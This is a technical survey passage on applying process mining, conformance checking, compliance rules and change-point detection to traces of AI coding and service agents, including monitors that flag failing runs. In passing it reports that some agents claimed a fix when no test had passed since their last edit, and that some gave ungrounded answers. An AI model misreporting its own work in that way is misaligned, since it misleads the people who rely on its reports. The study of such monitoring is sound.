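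The Alpha Miner is unusable on these logs, as expected from how it handles loops. The Heuristics and Inductive Miners reproduce almost everything in the logs, but their models also allow far more than the agents did. On SWE-agent, roughly four-fifths of the next steps allowed by the Heuristics model and seven-eighths of those allowed by the Inductive model never occurred at that point in a run.

More orderly processes give better results. In *Automated Event Log Generation from Unstructured Text Using Finetuned LLMs* (2026), the Heuristics Miner reached a precision of 0.90 on a log of traffic fines. Even on Fasolino's emergency department log, where 1,754 patient stays followed 884 different sequences, the Inductive Miner reached a precision of 0.71 with perfect fitness. But that log had only six activities, compared with 24 for SWE-agent. Fasolino interprets this combination of fitness and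 precision as a sign that no standard procedure exists, so the model can describe the work but not constrain it. This interpretation also seems right for coding agents.

Cho and colleagues attribute the high precision on telecom to its constrained workflow. They count five distinct paths in 1,824 telecom runs, compared with 1,730 in 2,000 SWE-agent runs.

However, the telecom figures look suspicious. The dataset has 42 activities, but its Alpha net has only four transitions, so the miners probably received much coarser labels. The count of five paths also doesn't fit the results of a separate test, in which telecom runs averaged about 63 events and a trained neural network's predictions still had about 0.84 bits of uncertainty per event. That adds up to about 53 bits per run, while picking one of five paths takes at most 2.3 bits.

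In the airline and retail parts of the same benchmark, where the nets have one transition for each activity, the Heuristics Miner's precision was only 0.20 and 0.21. So at least some of the difference between SWE-agent and telecom may come from the labels. It would be worth rerunning the telecom comparison with all 42 activities before concluding that constrained agents are easy to model.

### Cho and colleagues' automaton

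Cho and colleagues propose a simpler model, a finite-state automaton, which is a set of states with labelled arrows between them. They also use it to predict failures, and report that one automaton can fit the runs of four language models.

The construction has three steps:

1. Build a tree with one node for every distinct beginning of a run. The example log gives 15 nodes, counting the empty beginning.
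2. Merge all the nodes whose last activity is the same. This leaves six states, one for the start and one for each activity.
3. Remove any arrow that occurs only once in the whole log, unless it is the only way out of its state. This removes the arrow from edit to submit.

The result is the directly-follows graph with some rare arrows removed. On the example log, it accepts the same complete runs as the Heuristics Miner's model.

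The automaton always has one more state than there are activities, which gives 7 to 43 states across the twelve datasets. Building it took at most about a tenth of a second on the datasets that Cho and colleagues timed. Its fitness on new runs was at least 0.997. It rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real runs with their events shuffled.

These figures measure different things from the miners' figures, so the two aren't directly comparable, even though these seem far better. Fitness here is the share of a run's events that the automaton can follow, not a count of tokens. A run may also end in any state, whereas a Petri net normally has to reach its end, so an agent that quits after one search has a fitness of 1 here.

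The rejection rate isn't comparable with the miners' precision either. The automaton rejects a sequence if it contains even one forbidden pair of neighbours, and a long shuffled run has many pairs. SWE-agent runs average 87 steps, or 86 pairs. If a very loose model allowed nine out of ten possible pairs, and the pairs were independent, a shuffled run of that length would pass with probability 0.9⁸⁶, or about one in 9,000. Even this model would therefore reject more than 99.9% of such runs.

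A harder test is to make one small change to a real run. When Cho and colleagues swapped two neighbouring events, the automaton rejected 93 to 100% of the altered runs. When they deleted one event, which resembles a skipped step, it rejected from 61% on telecom to 98% on SWE-smith. The 97% rate for deletions on SWE-agent is probably due largely to the message format. About half the events in that dataset are messages to the agent, which normally alternate with its actions, so deleting almost any event breaks the pattern.

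With probabilities on its arrows, the automaton is nearly identical to a bigram model, which predicts each activity from the one before it. Cho and colleagues found that the two differed by less than 0.001 bits per event on all twelve datasets. The bigram is a strong baseline. On five datasets, the average uncertainty about the next activity was 2.44 bits when only the frequency of each activity was known, 0.93 bits when the previous activity was known, and 0.73 bits with the best method that used a longer memory.

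A bigram's weakness is that it leaves out everything before the last step. Suppose agents sometimes read a file between editing and testing, and sometimes between testing and submitting. The log then contains arrows from edit to read and from read to submit. The automaton will accept edit-read-submit, which skips the tests, because its "read" state is the same whether or not the agent has run them.

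### How many runs are enough

Cho and colleagues derive a bound on the number of runs needed to see every arrow at least once. Let *p* be the smallest probability that a given arrow appears in a run. The probability of missing that arrow in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−Np). With *r* arrows, the probability of missing any of them is at most r × e^(−Np). To keep this below δ, the analyst needs

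N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

For SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues use 51 arrows, a minimum probability of 0.01 and a confidence of 95%, so δ is 0.05. This gives 100 × ln(1,020), or about 693 runs. Seeing one particular path of the same rarity takes only 299 runs, because there is one path to miss instead of 51 arrows.

The bound depends heavily on the minimum probability, which the analyst doesn't know in advance. If the rarest arrow appears in one run per thousand, the requirement rises to about 6,930 runs. Runs that resemble one another also carry less information than independent ones, and Cho and colleagues found that this similarity raised the number needed by about 11% on average.

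Another problem is that the bound counts an arrow as found after one sighting, but step 3 of the construction usually removes arrows that occur only once. In safety work, the rarest arrows may matter most. Requiring every arrow to appear in two runs would raise the figure from 693 to about 920.

Even unlimited data may not reveal the true process. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that positive examples alone, meaning sequences the process can produce, are not enough to identify every process of this kind. Suppose an analyst has seen agents test between one and six times before submitting. The true limit may be six or ten, or there may be no limit. If the analyst guesses that there is no limit, no future run can disprove the guess. If the analyst always guesses the highest number seen so far, the guess will always be wrong if there is no limit.

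Failed runs can't serve as negative examples, because the agent still produced them. A negative example is a sequence that the agent could never produce, so no log contains one.

Cho and colleagues tested older algorithms and found two extremes. EDSM merged everything into a single state that accepts any sequence. RPNI merged so little before its time limit that its model of SWE-agent still had 59,510 states. An analyst has to use other criteria to choose a level of merging between these extremes. Tacke genannt Unterberg and colleagues argue that there is never one correct model, because a model's quality depends on its purpose.

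### Using discovery to debug an agent

Discovery is most convincing as a debugging tool, since a developer only needs the model to show behaviour worth investigating. Fournier and colleagues used it this way on their 290 runs of a three-agent calculator. They labelled each event with the agent and the tool, so "manager, addition" and "calculator, addition" were different activities.

The Heuristics Miner's graph showed the unnecessary calls to the parentheses tool. A second method, causal discovery, used the timing of the calls to infer which ones triggered others, and its graph showed the manager doing arithmetic. The researchers first gave the manager an empty list of tools, but it still called some. They then rewrote the instructions to say that only the calculator could use tools, and after that only the calculator did.

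The team also examined a fork where either the calculator or the manager performed the addition after a division. A language model searched the agents' instructions for a rule to explain the fork. It found one that put addition after division but did not specify which agent should do it. This is useful because the developer then knows what to clarify. Still, the study covers one toy program and one formula, and the problems it found would be fairly easy to spot by reading a handful of runs.

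In *COMPASS*, Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth (2025) studied a larger example, an agent that answers questions about semiconductor supply chains by writing database queries. The agent has three tools, which search for entities, describe an entity and run a query. For each version of the prompt, the team asked 69 questions ten times each, for a total of 690 runs.

The researchers split the runs by whether the agent judged itself successful and compared the two directly-follows graphs. In unsuccessful runs, the agent went straight from searching to querying 14% of the time, compared with 9% in successful ones. They added a rule to the prompt that restricted this shortcut, and its overall frequency fell from 10% to 5%. They later added a second rule telling the agent to alternate between exploring the data and querying it.

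The table below shows the effect on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that here compares the query's results with the correct ones. A "hop" is one link the agent has to follow in the data.

| Question type | Original prompt | Restricted shortcut | Alternating phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Two hops | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Three hops | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Four hops | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

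Both new prompts did better on the easier questions and worse on the hardest ones. Dorsch and colleagues suggest that fixed steps made the agent more reliable but also more rigid. The evidence that process mining improved the agent is modest, because they tested the new prompts on the same 69 questions they had used to find the problem. The claim that behaviour became more consistent is weaker still, because the variation between repeated runs fell for only 24 of the 69 questions.

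### Turning traces into programs

Some developers want to replace a recurring agent task with an ordinary program. To do this, they need to know which calls depend on earlier ones, and the order of events is a poor guide. El Yadouni and Li (2026), in *TraceCompiler*, tested how well order predicts dependency on 3,350 artificial travel dialogues with 15,775 known dependencies between calls. When they assumed that every call depended on the one just before it, only 58% of the proposed links were real.

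A frequency measure similar to the Heuristics Miner's hardly helped. It reached an F1 of 0.712, compared with 0.711 for simple adjacency. A rule that looked at the arguments did much better, at 0.936. It linked each call to an earlier call that could have produced a value in its arguments. (This rule had more information to work with, since the other two saw only the order of the tools.)

The rule's success depends heavily on recency. Elimination still left about eight earlier calls, on average, as possible sources of a value, and the rule picked the most recent. When El Yadouni and Li picked one at random instead, the share of correct links fell from 93% to 40%. Recency may work less well on real agents, whose traces are messier than dialogues generated from templates.

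The full system uses a language model to analyse the traces and write the program. On three runs of a task that requests money through the payment app Venmo, it reduced 34 calls to 11. El Yadouni and Li then tested each run using only the branches that appeared in the other two. The program passed 15 of 21 checks, although it relied on some handwritten code to interpret the requests. All six failures came from one run, whose recipient was not in the Venmo friend list. The other two runs had never needed the phone's contacts, so the program had no branch for using them. It stopped and asked for help without requesting any money.

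The system did not produce a program for a second task, changing a music playlist, because the traces didn't show whether the agent should add or remove songs. A wrong guess would have altered the user's library.

El Yadouni and Li note that a trace records the path an agent took, but not the other paths that would have worked. They had claimed that the Venmo program needed both ways of finding a recipient, because the traces contained both. They withdrew the claim after running the alternatives and finding that the phone's contacts alone were enough for all three requests.

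## Checking single runs for deviations

A run can deviate from a prescribed procedure or from a norm learned from earlier runs, and a run that deviates from one may conform to the other. If a team requires tests before every submission, the run S-R-E-U violates its procedure, but the Inductive Miner's model of the example log accepts it.

### Replaying and aligning a run

The simplest prescribed procedure is to search, read, edit, test and submit, once each and in that order. Its Petri net is a chain with one place between each activity and the next.

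Token replay of S-R-E-U begins with one token in the start place. Search, read and edit fire normally, and edit leaves a token in the place before the test. Submit requires a token from the place after the test, which is empty, so the replay adds one and counts it as missing. The token before the test is still there at the end and counts as remaining. The replay has produced five tokens, one at the start and one for each activity, and consumed five, one for each activity and one at the end. The fitness is ½ (1 − 1/5) + ½ (1 − 1/5) = 0.8.

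An alignment instead pairs the run with the complete path through the model that resembles it most:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | S | R | E | – | U |
| Model | S | R | E | T | U |

Each step that appears on only one side counts as one deviation, so this alignment has one. In the worst possible alignment nothing matches, which gives nine deviations, four from the steps of the run and five from the shortest path through the model. The fitness is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89.

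The alignment shows the analyst that a test is missing between the edit and the submission. Token replay is faster, because it goes through the run once without searching for the best path, but it only identifies the places where tokens were missing or left over. The two methods can also rank runs differently:

| Run | Token replay | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| S-R-E-T-U | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| S-R-E-U (no test) | 0.80 | 0.89 |
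| S-R-E-U-T (test after submitting) | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| S-R-E-T-E-T-U (second edit, also tested) | 0.88 | 0.83 |

The agent that tested both of its edits scored worse on alignment than the agent that tested nothing, because the procedure allows only one edit and the first agent's run has two extra steps. A prescribed model needs to include the variation the team allows.

Even with a better model, fitness is a poor way to find violations. Suppose the model allows repeated searching and reading, and an agent does ten rounds of both before it edits and submits without a test. The missing test lowers the alignment fitness of this 22-step run only to 1 − 1/27, or 0.96, and would lower it less in a longer run. For a rule that matters, the list of mismatched steps is more useful than the score.

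### Rules about the order of calls

A rule can set one requirement without restricting the rest of the run. *AgentLTL* provides a language for such rules, based on linear temporal logic. In this logic, G means "at every point in the run" and F means "now or at some later point". For example, G(search → F cite) requires the agent to cite something after every search.

For the coding agent, the obvious rule is G(edit → F test). This has a loophole, because S-R-E-U-T satisfies it: the test does come eventually. The operator "until" closes the loophole:

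G(edit → (not submit until test))

After any edit, the agent may not submit until it has run a test. This rule accepts S-R-E-T-U and S-R-E-T-E-T-U. It rejects S-R-E-U and S-R-E-U-T. It also rejects S-R-E-T-E-U, because the agent edited the code again after its last test.

*AgentLTL* gives an example of two runs with the same correct answer. One agent searched and read the code, while the other answered without retrieving anything. The second agent fails three checks that the first passes. An ordering check requires a search before the answer, and a call-presence check requires at least one call to the file-reading tool. A grounding check requires every entity in the answer, such as a function name, to appear in some tool's result. An analyst can apply the first two checks using tool names and positions, but the grounding check requires the results and the final answer, which default logging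 omits.

The compliance score is 1 minus the violated rules' share of the total weight of all the rules. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, breaking only the heaviest rule gives a score of 0.5. Software can also check the rules during a run by adding each proposed call to the calls so far and blocking it if it would break a rule. This works for a rule such as "no submission before a test", but a rule that a call must eventually happen can't be broken until the run ends.

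To test the framework, the researchers wrote 12 kinds of procedure, with loops and branches, that require 2 to 50 calls. The tools do simple integer arithmetic and have names like "tool_a", so a model can't rely on general knowledge. A program generates one correct trace for each task and derives the rules from it. Seven models each did 360 runs in each of three settings: no enforcement, a warning that blocks a call but lets the agent repeat it, and a stricter version that ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

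| Model | Compliance, no enforcement | With warnings | With stopping | Correct answers, no enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 99% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 43% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 83% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 94% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 56% |

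Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models but raised the share of correct answers by only about two percentage points on average. Stopping the run gave three models their lowest compliance, because a stopped agent can't recover from a mistake.

The models had the most trouble with the order of calls. They passed between 11% and 69% of the checks on the overall sequence, compared with at least 86% of the checks on how often they called each tool. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15% of the sequence checks but got 94% of the answers right. Some of its violations may be harmless, because the rules come from a single correct trace and models sometimes made calls in parallel that the procedure put in sequence. Qwen3-Next-80B had high compliance but got most of the answers wrong.

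The researchers also used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. Its compliance on the full benchmark rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and its accuracy from 13% to 57%. The compliance score made up only half of the reward, and the other half was for correct answers and similarity to the correct trace, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rules.

To test grounding, the team asked three models to locate functions and classes in 16 Python repositories. With the default prompt, the two larger models gave correct answers about half the time, and none of these answers passed the grounding check. The models may have memorized popular code during training, since accuracy fell from 52% on the most popular repositories to 24% on the least popular, although popular repositories also differ in size and complexity. A stricter prompt increased the number of grounded answers,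 but most of the increase came from refusals, which pass the check because they contain no entities to verify.

A language model that judged the same answers agreed with the grounding check 77.6% of the time. They would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because both rejected most answers: the judge accepted 6.4% and the check accepted 20.9%.

### How closely agents follow a plan

Many coding agents receive a plan in their instructions, but nothing forces them to follow it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how closely they do so, building on Graphectory's labels. The standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. The researchers compare a run with the plan in three ways:

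- Phase compliance is the share of the planned phases that occur at least once.
- Order compliance looks at where each planned phase first occurs. It is the size of the largest set of phases in the right order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Phase fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined, so unplanned kinds of work lower it.

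The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores. A run that only navigates and patches scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or 0.63 overall. A run that reproduces the bug before navigating, but otherwise follows the plan, scores 1, 0.75 and 1, or 0.91 overall.

These measures have two weaknesses. Only the first occurrence of a phase counts towards order, so an agent that validates its patch and then patches the code again without checking the new patch can still get a perfect score. The study also treats running a project's existing tests as work outside the plan, so an agent that follows all four phases and then runs those tests scores 0.93, less than if it had skipped them.

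The study covers 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model work on a code repository. Most of the analysis uses 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Four models worked under eight versions of the instructions. These included the standard plan, no plan, plans with phases removed, added or reordered, and a reminder of the plan every five steps. Two researchers checked the automatic phase labels for 320 actions and agreed with them almost perfectly.

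Under the standard plan, successful runs had significantly higher compliance for only two models, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. The difference for DeepSeek-V3 was small and could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 mini's failed runs were slightly more compliant than its successful ones, though this difference wasn't significant either. That model often skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, where it was more likely to fail.

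Removing the plan reduced the number of bugs each model fixed, but departing from the plan isn't necessarily harmful. Without the plan, each model fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with it. Liu and colleagues repeated the standard-plan runs to account for randomness, and 4 to 16 of these bugs per model still went unfixed. In the cases they inspected, the agent with the plan had written an incorrect test to reproduce the bug, then kept patching the code to pass that test. The agent without the plan skipped the reproduction phase and fixed the bug.

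Low compliance can also result from another failure. When the researchers removed reproduction from the plan, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls in the wrong format on 349 tasks, and repeated errors ended many runs early. Runs that end early cover fewer phases and fix fewer bugs. The reminders improved success for all four models but clearly raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3, so they probably helped the other three in some way that the compliance score doesn't measure.

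### Surprise as distance from a learned norm

When there is no written procedure, an analyst can measure how improbable each step is given past runs. The surprise of a step is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of that activity after the previous one. A step with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. Cho and colleagues estimate *p* from counts, adding one to each count so that an unseen step doesn't get a probability of zero.

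In the example log, the agent went from edit to test 11 times and from edit to submit once. There are five activities, so the estimated probabilities are 12/17 and 2/17. A test after an edit has a surprise of 0.50 bits, while a submission after an edit has a surprise of 3.09 bits. The same calculation for whole runs gives:

| Run | Total surprise | Average per step | Largest single surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
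| S-R-E-T-U | 2.70 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| S-R-E-U | 4.61 | 1.15 | 3.09 |
| S-R-E-T-E-T-U | 5.62 | 0.80 | 2.42 |

The total ranks the run with two tested edits as stranger than the run with no tests, but the average and the maximum reverse that order. All three measure rarity rather than error, so if most agents skipped their tests, testing would score as surprising.

### Which altered runs pass the check

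Cho and colleagues altered real runs by deleting a step, swapping two neighbouring steps, replacing one activity with another, or inserting an extra one. The table gives the percentage of altered runs that their automaton rejected.

| Dataset | Replace | Insert | Delete | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (coding) | 81 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 87 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Telecom service | 77 | 96 | 61 | 93 |
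| Airline service | 78 | 90 | 77 | 93 |
| Retail service | 79 | 92 | 80 | 95 |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 100 | 96 | 84 | 100 |
| AgentNet (desktop use) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

Deletions have the lowest detection rate in the table, although replacements were missed more often on both coding datasets. The automaton accepts a deletion whenever the step before the gap can be followed directly by the step after it. In the example log, it rejects S-R-E-U only because the arrow from edit to submit occurred once and the construction removed it. If two of the ten runs had skipped the tests, the arrow would have stayed, and the automaton would accept every later run that skipped them.

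This is a serious weakness for a safety check, because the training runs are likely to already contain any shortcut that agents often take. The experiment's alterations are random, so the rejection rates are probably higher than they would be for real agents' shortcuts.

### Does deviation predict failure?

Replay fitness by itself does not predict failure. Cho and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.50, which is no better than chance. Almost every run, successful or not, fits the automaton nearly perfectly, so fitness scores vary too little to separate failures from successes.

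They got much better results from a classifier with more detailed features. For each state of the automaton, it uses the number of visits, the length of the messages, the error rate and the timing. It also uses five measures based on surprise, including the average, the maximum and the change between the two halves of the run. On runs that the classifier hadn't seen, the AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.94:

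| Dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Telecom service | 0.94 |
| WebArena | 0.90 |
| AgentNet | 0.89 |
| Airline service | 0.86 |
| SWE-agent | 0.80 |
| Retail service | 0.78 |
| OSWorld (desktop use) | 0.77 |
| SWE-smith | 0.70 |

A names-only trace omits message lengths and error rates, but this made little difference on the coding datasets. In a separate comparison with a simpler classifier, features based only on the sequence of activities reached 0.79 on SWE-agent and 0.70 on SWE-smith, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for the detailed features.

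Average surprise alone did not reliably identify failing runs. It scored 0.72 on SWE-smith but 0.45 on SWE-agent, slightly worse than guessing. One possible reason is that a failing run is less surprising when most runs fail, and more than four-fifths of the SWE-agent runs failed, compared with only a quarter of the SWE-smith runs.

Some of the predictive power also comes from information that nearly reveals the result. The most heavily weighted feature on SWE-agent was whether the run ended with a submission. An agent that never submits a fix is very unlikely to succeed, but this feature is known only once the run has ended, so it can't help predict the outcome earlier.

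A bigger problem is that the classifier may have learned which tasks are hard. In the customer-service data, four language models attempted the same tasks, and Cho and colleagues split the runs at random. The training set could therefore include other attempts at a task in the test set, and the classifier may be able to recognize the task from the tools used. Classifiers trained on one model's runs also worked on another's, with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.88 on the original model's runs. The researchers interpret this as evidence that signs of failure carry over between models, but it could also be because the models struggled with the same tasks.

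Better evidence comes from training on SWE-smith and testing on SWE-agent, which gave 0.72. This suggests that at least some of the signal doesn't depend on the specific task. The signal could still reflect a general tendency for hard tasks to produce long, repetitive runs.

### The early-warning rule

Cho and colleagues built a monitor that flags a run while someone can still act on the warning. It looks for agents that keep returning to states they have already visited. The main rule on SWE-agent combines a threshold of 0.778 on this "cycle rate" with a minimum number of different states. A second rule flags an agent that stays in one state for five or more steps. The monitor fired after 32% of the run on average and reached an F1 of 0.904.

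F1 combines the precision of the alerts (85.9%) with the share of failures caught (95.5%). Because 84.3% of the test runs failed, a monitor that flagged every run immediately would have a precision of 84.3% and catch every failure, for an F1 of 0.914. The early-warning rule has a lower F1, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge.

The figures for 1,000 runs show what the rule does in practice:

| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
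|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 805 | 132 |
| Not flagged | 38 | 25 |
| Total | 843 | 157 |

Cho and colleagues report that stopping flagged runs would avoid 68% of the remaining computation on average. However, the rule also flags 84% of the successful runs, so stopping them would lose most of the successful fixes.

The results on other datasets are mixed. On the airline data, flagged runs failed at 1.27 times the base rate, but the alert came only 56% of the way through the run on average. On the retail data, flagged runs failed slightly less often than the average run. On SWE-smith, the monitor caught every failure, but its precision was no better than the base rate.

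A stricter threshold is more promising. When the monitor flagged only runs with a cycle rate above 0.957, every alert on SWE-agent was correct, but it caught only 11.3% of failures. In a test set of 400 runs, this is about 38 alerts, so the true rate of false alerts could still be several percent. An operator might reasonably use this rule to stop a few runs that are likely to fail, but not to decide which of the remaining runs to trust.

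AUROC, which measures how well the early signal ranks runs, is a fairer measure of that signal. On SWE-agent, it was 0.66 at 25% of the run. A live monitor can't use that exact checkpoint, because no one knows in advance how long the run will be.

### Length, loops and skipped tests

Several studies have looked for simpler signs of trouble, such as run length. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three coding agents on two versions of the SWE-bench benchmark. Failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, which suggests that an operator could save money by stopping long runs early.

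Harder tasks take longer and fail more often. *Beyond Resolution Rates* accounts for this by using 19 agents that attempted the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when the study compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones. Length is therefore not a reliable sign of failure after accounting for the task.

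The reversal doesn't show that longer runs are better, either. The comparison within a task is between different agents, and the stronger agents may take more steps. To settle the question, researchers would need many runs of the same agent on the same task.

Loops have a similar problem. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,500 runs from five combinations of agent software and language model, each run on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It defined a search loop as at least ten searches or file reads in a row with no edit or test between them. The table shows how often search loops and two other patterns occurred.

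| Pattern | Successful runs | Failed runs | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 41% | 56% | 34% | 68% |
| Reading the same file at least three times within ten actions, with no edit to it between | 34% | 45% | 26% | 52% |
| No test near the end of the run | 63% | 58% | 60% | 63% |

Search loops are more common in failed runs, but the difference between easy and hard tasks is even larger. Based on the study's counts, if the chance of a search loop depended only on whether a task was easy, medium or hard, loops would occur in about 43% of successful runs and 50% of failed ones. That difference is roughly two-fifths of the actual gap between successful and failed runs. For repeated reading, the same calculation explains about half the gap. The difficulty labels are rough human estimates of how long a fix would take, so difficulty may explain more of both gaps.

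Search loops were also more common in failed runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, so they seem to be a fairly stable warning sign for coding agents. They may not work for other kinds of agent. Cho and colleagues counted how often agents returned to an earlier state. Failed SWE-agent runs had about twice as many returns as successful ones (54.8 compared with 25.3). On WebArena, successful runs had more (9.9 compared with 6.4), perhaps because going back is a normal part of exploring a website.

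The results for skipped tests are even less clear. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs were slightly more likely than failed ones to have no test near the end, while on SWE-bench Pro, failed runs were more likely to have none. Shu and colleagues checked only those of the last five actions that came after the final edit, so an agent that ran its tests and then took several other actions would count as having skipped them. A reviewer would be more concerned about a narrower pattern, in which the agent announces that it has fixed the bug but no test has passed since its last edit. This occurred in 9.5% of failed runs and 7.6% of successful ones.

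*Beyond Resolution Rates* seems to contradict this, because agents that used a larger share of their steps for validation fixed more bugs (correlation 0.50), and agents that waited longer before their first edit also did better (0.68). However, these correlations are across 19 agents, and each agent used much the same strategy on easy and hard tasks. They are therefore better evidence of which agents are good than of which of an agent's runs will fail. One agent, Trae with the Doubao model, fixed 78% of the bugs while using only 0.1% of its steps for validation.

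Comparing a failed run with a successful run on the same task controls for difficulty more directly. Shu and colleagues align the two runs, much as a conformance checker aligns a run with a model, and look for differences. The choice of files was the largest difference in 39% to 95% of the pairs, depending on which agents they compared. They concluded that the choice of files was too coarse to separate success from failure, and that the choice of functions within those files was more informative. The failed run typically diverged in its choice of functions about 20 steps before it ended. A developer can use the point where the runs diverge to decide where to start reading a failed run, but only after another agent has solved the same task.

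## Dividing a finished run into phases

The easiest way to divide a run is to give each call a phase label and merge neighbouring calls with the same label. Liu and colleagues do this with Graphectory's labels, so three localisation steps, two patches and a validation step become three phases with lengths 3, 2 and 1. The result depends heavily on single calls. If an agent reads a file between two edits, merging produces three phases where most people would see one. Change-point methods and hidden Markov models reduce this problem by using many calls together.

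### A cost for each segment and a penalty for each cut

Truong, Oudre and Vayatis (2018), in *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*, break each method down into a cost function, a search method and a constraint on the number of changes. The cost of a segment is low when its items are alike. When the number of changes is unknown, the usual approach is to choose the cuts that minimise

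total = sum of the segment costs + penalty × number of cuts

The multinomial cost is a natural choice for activity labels. Each label's probability *p* is its share of the calls in the segment, and each call adds −ln *p* to the total, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Suppose an agent searches and reads three times, then edits and tests three times, producing the trace S-R-S-R-S-R-E-T-E-T-E-T. Without a cut, each of the four labels has a probability of 1/4, so the trace's negative log-likelihood is 12 × ln 4 = 16.64 nats. A cut in the middle leaves two equally common labels in each half, which reduces the total to 12 × ln 2 = 8.32 nats.

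A common penalty is the Bayesian information criterion. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, give it as *p* ln *n*, where *n* is the number of items and *p* is the number of parameters that a cut adds. Here a cut adds four: its position and three label probabilities (the fourth probability follows from the other three). The formula assumes a cost of twice the negative log-likelihood, so the penalty for the cost used here is half as large, or (4/2) × ln 12 = 4.97 nats.

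| Cuts | Segment costs | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.64 | 0 | 16.64 |
| After call 6 | 8.32 | 4.97 | 13.29 |
| After calls 1 and 6 | 7.52 | 9.94 | 17.46 |

The middle cut saves more than the penalty it adds. Another cut inside either half could save at most that half's total of 4.16 nats, which is less than the penalty. The last row shows the best of these extra cuts, which saves only 0.79 nats.

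Truong and colleagues warn that a small penalty produces cuts that reflect only noise, while a large one leaves only the biggest changes or none at all. In this simple example, any penalty between about 0.9 and 8.3 gives the same answer. The usable range is narrower for real traces, especially with detailed labels. With 24 activities, the number in the SWE-agent dataset that Cho and colleagues used, each cut adds 24 parameters. For a run of 87 events, the penalty is 12 × ln 87, or about 54 nats. A single cut can improve the fit by at most 87 × ln 2, or about 60 nats, and only if it falls in the middle and the two halves have no labels in common. An analyst who wants to find phases this way should probably merge the labels into a few broad groups first.

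### How PELT finds the best cuts

Even twelve calls can be divided in 2,048 ways, and the number doubles with each further call. An older algorithm called optimal partitioning avoids trying them all. Let F(s) be the lowest possible total for the first *s* calls. If the last cut comes after call *t*, the total is the best result up to *t*, plus the cost of the final segment, plus one penalty β:

F(s) = minimum over t < s of [F(t) + cost of calls t+1 to s + β]

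Setting F(0) to −β removes the penalty for the first segment. The algorithm computes F(1), F(2) and so on, reusing earlier results each time.

In the example, the best division of the first eight calls has no cut, with a total of 10.04, compared with 10.52 for a cut after call 6. Once the ninth call is included, the cut gives the lower total, at 11.04 compared with 11.80 for no cut. The new phase therefore has to last three calls before the method detects it.

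PELT, short for "pruned exact linear time", is Killick and colleagues' faster version. With the log-likelihood cost, it discards a candidate cut *t* as soon as

F(t) + cost of calls t+1 to s ≥ F(s)

At any later point, the best division with its last cut at *s* then has a total no higher than that of any division with its last cut at *t*. For example, at the tenth call, the candidate after call 2 gives 1.39 + 11.09 = 12.48, which is more than F(10) = 11.90. As *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) explains, PELT can drop this candidate permanently and is still guaranteed to find the optimum.

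PELT's running time grows in proportion to the length of the data if changes keep occurring at a steady rate. In the worst case, it prunes nothing and the time grows with the square of the length. Even then, a run of 100 calls takes only 5,050 comparisons, so speed hardly matters at that length.

PELT's exactness matters because binary segmentation, a popular approximate method, can miss real phase changes. Binary segmentation makes the best single cut, then repeats the process inside each part. Suppose an agent alternates between searching and reading for eight calls, between editing and testing for the next eight, and between searching and reading again for the last eight. The best single cut improves the fit by 4.19 nats, less than the penalty of 6.36 per cut, so binary segmentation stops without making any. The two correct cuts together improve the fit by 15.28 nats, more than their combined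 penalty of 12.71, so PELT finds both. Agents often go back to reading after a failed fix, so this pattern is probably common.

### Interleaved work and shared tool names

The multinomial cost depends only on the mix of labels in each segment. Suppose the agent makes the same twelve calls in the order S-R-E-T-S-R-E-T-S-R-E-T because it is fixing three small bugs one after another. The mix of labels hardly changes during the run and the best cut saves only 1.59 nats, so PELT reports a single segment, although many people would mark three phases.

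Yang and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in their bug-fixing runs. The agents browsed code mainly in the early stages, then alternated between editing the program and validating the changes. Change-point detection may therefore find the move from investigation to repair but not separate repair from validation.

The problem is worse when calls share a tool name. If all twelve calls go through the shell and the analyst labels them by tool name, the only label has a probability of 1. A single segment then fits the whole trace perfectly, so no cut can improve the fit.
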